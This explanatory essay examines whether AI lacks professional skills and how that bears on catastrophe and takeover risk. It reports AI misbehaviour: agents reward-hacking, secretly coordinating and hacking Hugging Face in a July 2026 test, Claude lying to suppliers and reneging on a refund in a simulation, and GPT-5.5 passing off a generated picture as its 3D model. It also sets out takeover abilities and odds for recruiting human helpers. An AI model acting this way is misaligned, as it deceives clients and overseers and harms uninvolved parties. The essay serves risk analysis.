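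The Remote Labor Index has the lowest scores, although its projects require hardly any knowledge of a particular workplace. A freelancer had completed every project, so by the test of what a human could do with the same access, most of the AI failures came from a lack of skill or tools. Almost half of the early deliverables were of poor quality. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models got up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent to criticize their drafts. Some of the improvement since launch therefore comes from better equipment. In October 2026, Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project.

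The Center for AI Safety found that AI models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones. This casts doubt on attempts to predict when AI will handle a four-month lawsuit by extrapolating from the length of the programming tasks it can do.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. The best system passed 45.9% of them, even though all the tasks have verifiable outcomes.

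A single score also doesn't show how dependable a system is. Suppose two systems each succeed 70% of the time. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so an employer can safely give it those. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so it would get a given task right four times in a row only 24% of the time. Mercor (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had solved 56.3% of the tasks in a revised version of APEX-Agents in all four attempts, the best result of any model. On some tasks, models searched for missing information in one attempt but not in the next. The information was equally available both times, so not searching for it was a failure of skill.

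Some newer tests measure this skill directly. HiL-Bench, also from Scale Labs, scores agents on whether they notice that they are missing something and ask a useful question about it. By October the best model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. This is encouraging, because a system that asks good questions can get much of the local information it needs from the people who have it.

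### Running a small shop

In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

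Claude lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes because customers asked for them, then sold them at a loss. It also charged $3 for a cola that staff could take free from a nearby fridge, and kept the price after a customer told it about the free cola, so a lack of local information doesn't fully explain the mistake. When someone pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

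Later in 2025 Anthropic tried again with newer models, better software and more shops. The business mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic's best guess was that procedures had helped most, such as making the system check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Offices give people checklists for the same reason. But when *The Wall Street Journal* put a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a games console, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. One reporter persuaded it partly with forged company documents. A human shopkeeper who received the same messages would probably have been suspicious.

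In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business for Andon Labs and turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. It also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so this isn't evidence of how it would treat clients under other instructions. But a client who learned of this would have good reason to distrust it, and more business skill wouldn't change that.

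### Licences, liability and confidentiality

Clients can rely on a professional licence as evidence that someone has trained and passed the examinations, and regulators can revoke it if that person does the job badly. Revoking a language model's licence would serve no useful purpose, so regulators usually hold a person or a company responsible for what the model does.

American states generally forbid unlicensed people from practising law, and often count advice on a particular person's case as practice. England reserves only some legal work for authorized people, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in most courts. An AI system in England could therefore lawfully advise the café owner but not run her defence. In 2025 England's regulator of solicitors authorized Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The client approves every step,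 the system is not allowed to suggest case law, and named solicitors are accountable for what it produces.

Illinois is stricter about therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act lets licensed therapists use AI for administration and, with the client's written consent, for support such as analysing recorded sessions. But they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or produce treatment plans without a professional's review. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it probably doesn't stop a resident from telling an ordinary chatbot about a bad week. Nevada restricted AI therapy in the same year.

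By contrast, Utah began a pilot scheme in January 2026 that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the system works alone only after that. Under this approach, an AI system can gain permission for one task at a time, based on evidence of its performance.

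Even where AI is legal, malpractice law adds a burden to using it, because professionals who can be sued for its mistakes have good reason to check its work. A client who sues normally has to show that a professional fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the harm. If the bad advice came from an AI system, the professional who relied on it, their employer or the developer might be responsible, but courts have decided few such cases. They are unlikely to hold the software itself responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own misleading advice to a passenger.

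A rule that a person must check everything can cancel most of the benefit of a faster and better model. An average GDPval task took an expert 404 minutes and GPT-5 about 4.5 minutes, but reviewing GPT-5's work took an expert 109 minutes. GPT-5 beat the professional's version in 39% of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that if the expert redid all the others, the whole process would be only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Even if GPT-5's work were always good enough, the review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times (404 ÷ 113.5), though reviewers would probably get quicker with practice.

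Confidentiality rules matter because clients hold things back from people who might repeat them. The man accused of fraud can tell his lawyer that one of the dates is false, and the law will usually protect the conversation. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a real defendant in a fraud case couldn't withhold from prosecutors documents he had prepared with Claude on his own initiative, even though he later sent them to his lawyers. Claude isn't a lawyer, and its terms didn't promise him secrecy. A careful client will therefore tell an AI system less than he would tell a lawyer, so the system will give him worse advice. Changing the law to protect these conversations could improve the advice without any change to the model.

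### Whether people want a person

When Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in December 2022, 79% said they wouldn't want to use an AI chatbot if they were seeking mental health support, though hardly anyone had tried one. In a 2025 survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, about one in eight had used chatbots for advice when sad, angry or nervous, and more than nine in ten of those found the advice helpful. The surveys covered different people and asked different questions, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind. But they suggest that what people say they would refuse is a poor guide to what they will use when it is free and available at any hour.

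Experiments that change only the label are better evidence. In 2024, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed people identical answers to medical questions. Readers who believed AI was involved found the answers less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow them. In law, Eike Schneiders and colleagues found in 2025 that people were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but about equally willing to act on either when they did.

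Experience can raise or lower trust. The patients who talked to AMIE in Boston thought better of medical AI afterwards. But Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched a statistical formula make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human. They forgave the human's mistakes more easily. In a later experiment, people were much more willing to use an imperfect formula if they could adjust its answers slightly.

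Distrust will therefore probably fade for routine work that goes well and return quickly after a visible mistake. Some distrust is reasonable. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model, but the model was malformed and the picture came from an image generator. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. A client who couldn't open the 3D file would have been in much the same position as the automated judge.

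People can also prefer a human even after seeing proof that the AI is just as good. Someone who wants a human to hear her confession or argue for her in court isn't predicting that the human will do it better, so no success rate will change her mind.

### Whether delay shows a lack of ability

A doctor who moves from Lyon to Chicago needs a new licence to practise, but she is as skilled as before. People who expect AI to master the professions soon can similarly argue that licensing and distrust may keep AI out of courts and clinics for years, and that this wouldn't be evidence that it couldn't do the work.

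Narayanan accepts much of this. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, because AI's economic potential is "not gated by capability". He thinks the remaining work is to make systems reliable, connect them to existing software, give them the tacit knowledge of fields such as law and medicine, and change the regulations. He expects this to take decades of gradual adoption, whatever companies achieve in their laboratories.

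His list includes both regulation, which is a matter of authority, and reliability, which is a skill by the test at the start of this section. A solicitor who missed one filing deadline in four would be incompetent, however brilliant her other work. Narayanan's team found that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, while accuracy rose sharply. That is a reason to expect slow progress. But automated researchers could work on reliability in a laboratory, at least for tasks they can repeat there, whereas they couldn't change regulation that way.

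The best answer to the example of the doctor from Lyon is that she had already learned medicine on real patients before she left, while an AI system may still need experience that the rules prevent it from getting. This difference is the main support for Reed's argument that skill has to wait for deployment, since a system that is barred from practising can't learn from practice.

How much this matters depends on how complete the exclusion is. Illinois can't stop a company from running a supervised trial in Massachusetts, and the schemes in Utah and England let systems gain experience while people remain responsible. Distrust similarly slows things down. The university counselling centre had roughly enough suitable patients each year to compare two approaches to treatment. If only one patient in five agreed to see an AI therapist, the same comparison would take about five years at that centre,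 or one year at five such centres. A company with money can avoid most of that delay by paying for more centres.

An AI system can't easily get practice with the full range of patients. Those who agree to see it will tend to be comfortable with software and not too ill, and regulators will sensibly start with such patients too. A system could see 100,000 of them and still have little practice with someone who has walked out on two therapists and would refuse to talk to a machine.

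## Could an AI system cause a catastrophe without these skills?

A patient's refusal to talk to an AI system can keep it from treating him, but won't protect the clinic's computers from being hacked by it. Cotra and Narayanan argued about this difference. Cotra argued that AI can't replace every job until the slowest adopters accept it, whereas people who use AI to do harm don't need a licence, and a first disaster requires only that one method work in one place.

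Suppose there are 20 possible routes to a disaster, and a system has a 10% chance of completing each one. If the chances are independent, it has an 88% chance of completing at least one and practically no chance of completing all 20. The chances probably aren't independent, because one missing ability, such as staying hidden, could block most of the routes. Whether a system could cause a disaster without the skills of a good lawyer or therapist therefore depends largely on which abilities the routes share, and on whether those professions need the same ones.

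Narayanan replied that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual, whatever happened inside AI companies, and he asked for examples of specific harms. In 2025 he thought the world was in a fairly good position on cybersecurity, since defenders can automate their work too. He was much more worried about pandemics, which he thought the world would handle terribly even without AI. Cotra asked what he would do if a trial showed that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather control the materials and check buyers' identities than pause AI development. But he accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the ability from attackers.

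In the smallpox example, a person has the motive and does the physical work, while the AI provides knowledge, which it can do without being good with clients. Narayanan's confidence depends on society having time to adapt, and AI's lack of professional skill does little to guarantee that time.

### What a takeover would require

Much of the debate concerns a worse case, in which AI systems take control and people can't get it back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree about which abilities this would take and at what level, but the published lists are similar. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026) uses nine dangerous capabilities from a 2023 paper, among them hacking, persuasion, political strategy and AI development. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes acquiring money and computing power. The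 table compares the main abilities, and control of physical production, with the work of lawyers, negotiators and therapists.

| Ability | Its use in a takeover | Overlap with professional work |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Building more capable successors | Hardly any |
| Hacking | Escaping the developer's control, taking money or computers | Hardly any |
| Long-term planning | Keeping a project going for months against opposition | Large: lawsuits and courses of treatment need it too |
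| Persuasion | Getting people to help, or to ignore a warning | Large: advocacy, negotiation and winning a patient's trust |
| Deception | Hiding aims and actions | Partial: professionals more often have to detect it |
| Political strategy | Finding allies and dividing opponents | Large for a negotiator, small for a therapist |
| Getting weapons | Threatening or killing people | Some medical knowledge, but no skill with patients |
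| Physical production | Keeping power stations and chip factories running | Small, except for managing people |

Research and hacking are closest to what AI systems already do well, and they overlap least with work for clients. The abilities that overlap most are easier to use for harm than for a client's benefit. A lawyer has to serve the client she has, whereas a system looking for an accomplice can approach thousands of people and needs only one to agree. Suppose 1% agree to help, 10% report it, and the rest ignore it. Its chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. If it chooses people more carefully, so that only 1% report it, its chance rises to 50% without it becoming more persuasive.

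Otto admits that nobody knows how much of each ability would be enough. In a comment on the announcement, Thomas Kwa mentioned METR's initial guess at a warning threshold for AI that copies itself and survives without its developers. The threshold is the ability to do tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. Kwa didn't know the exact reasoning behind it, but he pointed out that people can't really start a viable company with a plan that takes only about a week.

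### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The best evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

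The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for their research, which averaged eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
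|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It helped them a little at most. None of the human persuaders was reliably better than the AI.

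The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how much people's views shifted, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

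In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers raised 6.6p more per person than a control conversation, and the AI raised 21.3p more, over three times the canvassers' gain.

These results are weak evidence of skill in law or therapy. A therapist who replied to a patient's "fine" with 294 words and a dozen facts would probably put the patient off. The people in the study were also strangers with little at stake, and Hackenburg and colleagues say experienced negotiators might do better than the humans they tested. Spoken conversation could also give different results.

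They are stronger evidence about harmful influence, because a fraudster or a rogue AI system often needs someone to do just one thing, within minutes. The result of this kind of persuasion can also be measured quickly, so developers could use it as a training reward far more easily than a patient's recovery. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, partly because the full set is labelled with how well each attempt worked and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

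When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the canvassers' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a measurable effect on a new donation decision. An AI system that needed the same people's help for years would have to keep persuading them. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

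### AI that no longer needs people

How long a hostile AI system would need people's help depends on what machines can do as well as on how persuasive the system is. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone she finds more useful than AGI: a population of AI systems that could keep growing if every human died. The systems would have to repair their power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do all this. Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy themselves.

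An AI system needs a much wider range of skills to be self-sufficient than to do research. It can do AI research with computers and electricity that people supply, but to produce its own chips it needs the skills of miners, electricians, chemists and repair crews. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra says she thinks AI is already close to being able to keep AI research going, slowly and badly, with no people involved. She expects future systems to learn the missing production skills from very little data. The main work would then be deploying them in enough places and building enough machines for them to operate.

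This breadth doesn't include law or therapy. A self-sufficient AI population could be hopeless with frightened people, because there might be no people left.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He has watched delivery robots that seemed ready six years ago spread very slowly. He also suggests that if everyone who works in the world's chip factories disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the staff know isn't written down.

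This argument is the same as the one about what a law firm's staff know, and Cotra gives similar answers. She expects that either companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, or AI will get good enough at learning to work things out by trial and error. Her first answer is the safer one for chip factories, where demand is enormous. It is weaker for all the mines and other businesses that supply them, where Lee expects a specialized robot to do 99% of a job and a person to do the rest.

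People skills matter most in the years before AI is fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If that number fell to a few thousand, willing or coerced workers might be enough, and she thinks AI could take over while it still depended on them. They wouldn't need much training. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him, Kokotajlo suggested that superintelligent AI could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Lee doubts that the number could get that low, because people have to be on site when equipment fails, such as when a machine jams at a mine in Chile.

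To keep even a few thousand reluctant workers at their jobs for years, an AI would need some of the skills of a good manager, negotiator or therapist. It would have to notice who was about to refuse, and why. It could try money or threats instead, which take less skill but give people a reason to report it. Poor social skill would make this kind of takeover harder, though we can only guess by how much.

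### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but METR's investigators learned that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that Cotra and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, analysed roughly 1,300 transcripts, and took no payment.

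The agents were trying to cheat. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits a flaw in how it is scored. The agents already had a way to get the answers, but expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about that check, which OpenAI had never run.

Here, a failure to understand people helped cause the harm. The agents were skilled enough to break into a real company, but they misunderstood what their examiners were doing. A lawyer who understood so little of what a judge cared about would lose cases, whereas these agents attacked an uninvolved company. Most of them would have had less reason to attack if they had known how OpenAI was really scoring them.

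The agents also worked well together, and some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the group. This supports a worry Cotra had raised with Narayanan, that AI systems might coordinate against people, so people can't simply rely on some systems to keep the others in check. But influencing copies of yourself is probably much easier than influencing a suspicious human, so the agents' cooperation is little evidence of skill with people.

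The incident also fits Narayanan's expectations in another respect. He wanted society to meet weak versions of a danger early, so that its defences could grow with the threat, and he told Cotra that safety shouldn't depend on models being unable to escape. Nobody died in July, and the investigators learned a great deal. But Cotra judged that the agents had come more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover, along a route that began with taking over the AI company. She expected agents to be able to keep a hidden operation running there within another six months. Her estimate of the distance covered is only an impression, and the remaining steps may include the hardest ones, such as physical production and fooling people who are actively looking.

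METR (2026) had found a similar imbalance about a month before the attack. The agents it studied inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Their software skills were evidently enough to do damage, but it would be hard to sustain without the skills they lacked.

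### Whether to watch the laboratories

Reed thinks policymakers' growing focus on AI research inside companies "may well be misplaced". If broad superintelligence requires practice that AI can get only through deployment, he argues, governments should pay more attention to who deploys AI and who holds the data. He expects companies to take over one industry after another, and thinks the owners of data about real work, particularly in Europe, have more bargaining power than they realize.

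Reed is also optimistic about rogue AI. He plays Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, and prepares elaborate strategies for weeks beforehand. They usually fail within minutes because the other players do things he hadn't foreseen. He predicts that a system that improved itself in isolation would do about as badly in its first attempt to take over the world.

The comparison works well for a system that has to outmanoeuvre governments, but it is less reassuring about one that only has to spread a virus or break into a company. A system that survived its first failure could also try again with a better plan. Reed's argument is about how soon AI will be good at everything, and the July attack required far less than that. The attack also began inside a laboratory, during a test of AI agents, and reached an outside company without anyone deploying them there. That is strong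 evidence against ignoring what happens before release.

Reed is more convincing when he complains that companies' safety policies have relied too heavily on one danger sign. In a footnote, he says that in 2024 and 2025 companies shifted from tracking whether models could copy themselves and survive to tracking mainly whether they could do AI research. A company that tracked only research ability could miss a system that was mediocre at research and very good at fraud. Watching the wider economy would also help show how close AI was to self-sufficiency. Cotra herself wants a detailed map of how many people the production of AI still needs at each stage, which nobody can make from inside a laboratory.

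She wants the laboratories watched as well, because a company far enough ahead could keep its best systems to itself. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she asked for companies to publish their highest internal test scores every few months, whether or not they had a product to release. She also wanted to know what share of their code AI both writes and reviews, and whether a model had ever lied about something important and covered it up. Companies have reasons to resist, since some of this information would help competitors and some would be embarrassing, but the request is mild compared with restricting what they may build. Narayanan supports it, although he thinks a secret leap in ability is unlikely. He said that seeing companies give AI broad authority over staff and money would substantially change his views.

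### How much warning there would be

If Kokotajlo and Lifland are right, people outside AI companies might have only weeks or months between the automation of AI research and AI that is better than experts at everything. Decent AI therapists would arrive far too late to serve as a warning. A useful warning would have to come from inside the companies, preferably before research was fully automated.

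Cotra told 80,000 Hours that, once research was automated, uncontrollable superintelligence might by default follow in about 12 months. She would use that time to shift AI from building better AI to defensive work, such as finding security flaws before attackers do, detecting new diseases and helping governments reach agreements. A lack of professional skill would make this harder, because an AI that is superb at research but useless at negotiation could hasten the danger without helping anyone agree on a response. Automated researchers might be able to develop the missing skills, but that would take up some of the 12 months. Cotra thinks people should start early on whatever AI will be slow to help with, including stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment.

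Reed thinks there should be years of warning before broad superintelligence, because each new skill would first appear, and sometimes fail, in products that customers use. Narayanan also expects plenty of warning, and told Cotra that if none came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured the right things. That is a lot to require, because companies and governments would have to keep looking even when most of the failures they found were minor, such as a chatbot giving a refund it shouldn't have.

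These timetables don't apply to harm that AI can already do. On Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said the July attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, but they were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to fool human investigators. To fool people, they would need a better idea of what a suspicious person looks for. Trial lawyers need the same understanding when they prepare a witness, so AI progress on that skill could make the next attack harder to notice.
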